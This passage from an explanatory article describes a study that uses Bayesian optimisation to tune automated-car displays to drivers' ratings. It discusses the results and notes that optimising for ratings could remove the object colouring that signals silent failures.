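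The algorithm could change 16 settings. Some switched a part of the display on or off, such as the colouring of detected objects or the symbol for what a pedestrian is about to do. Others changed its size or transparency. The method, called Bayesian optimisation, works in rounds:

1. The participant takes a 33-second ride through a simulated city and rates the display for qualities such as trust and mental workload.
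2. From all the ratings so far, the algorithm builds a statistical model that predicts the ratings for settings it has not yet tried, and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. It picks settings that either promise better ratings or would improve the model, and the next ride begins.

The algorithm searches for designs that can't be improved on any rating without getting worse on another.

Some participants went through 15 rounds that started from random settings. Others went through 10 rounds that started from a design by experts or by the participants themselves. The remaining participants used a fixed design or had no display. On the second and third days, the algorithm ran one more round per day for some of those with a display and left the design unchanged for the others.

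Over the three days, the group whose design the algorithm kept adjusting gave better ratings than the group with an unchanged design. Usefulness averaged 6.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9, and visual appeal averaged 6.0, compared with 4.8. Workload in the first group fell from 7.3 out of 20 on the first day to 4.4 on the third. People also trusted the displays developed from random settings more than a design that averaged eight experts' choices.

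The continuing group gave higher trust ratings overall, but the gap between the groups did not widen significantly from day to day. Neither group had had any extra rounds on the first day, so part of the gap may have been there by chance from the start. The evidence is better for workload, perceived safety, looks and usefulness, where the gap did change over time. Some of the improvement may also come from being consulted, since in a subsample of about 15 people, those whose display kept adapting felt much more strongly that the design was their own.

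The experiment didn't test whether the optimised designs would improve interventions, because nobody had to take over. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that the designs could affect how people monitor the car, and other experiments give reason to doubt that they would help. Kunze and colleagues found that their heartbeat display demanded more effort and lowered trust in fog, but gave people an extra second to avoid a crash. An algorithm that rewards trust and penalises effort would give that display a lower score for both. Helldin's bars would also lose points for trust. Beller's face would probably score well, and it did help people, so ratings alone can't distinguish displays that help from those that people merely like.

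A more specific danger is that the settings let the algorithm switch off the colouring of detected objects. A driver who finds it unsettling to see pedestrians go missing may well give better ratings once the colouring is gone. Fitting the display to her taste would then hide the errors that bother her and remove the one sign that could have alerted her to a silent failure.

The algorithm could optimise for correct interventions instead, but on the road it would have too little data to learn from. If a driver meets a relevant failure once in 100 hours, ten rounds would take 1,000 hours of driving. A simulator could supply failures much faster. In the car, the algorithm could use a stand-in, such as whether the driver looks up at the road after a mark appears, if someone had first shown that these glances lead to better takeovers.

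A carmaker could also limit what the algorithm can change. Drivers could have the colours and sizes they like, while warnings and marks on doubtful objects stay on and keep the same meaning in every car. Colley and colleagues suggest that safety or legal requirements may call for a more uniform design, and that changing a display after a driver has got used to it carries risks. For example, if drivers have learned that an orange outline means doubt, an update should not make it mean a bicycle.
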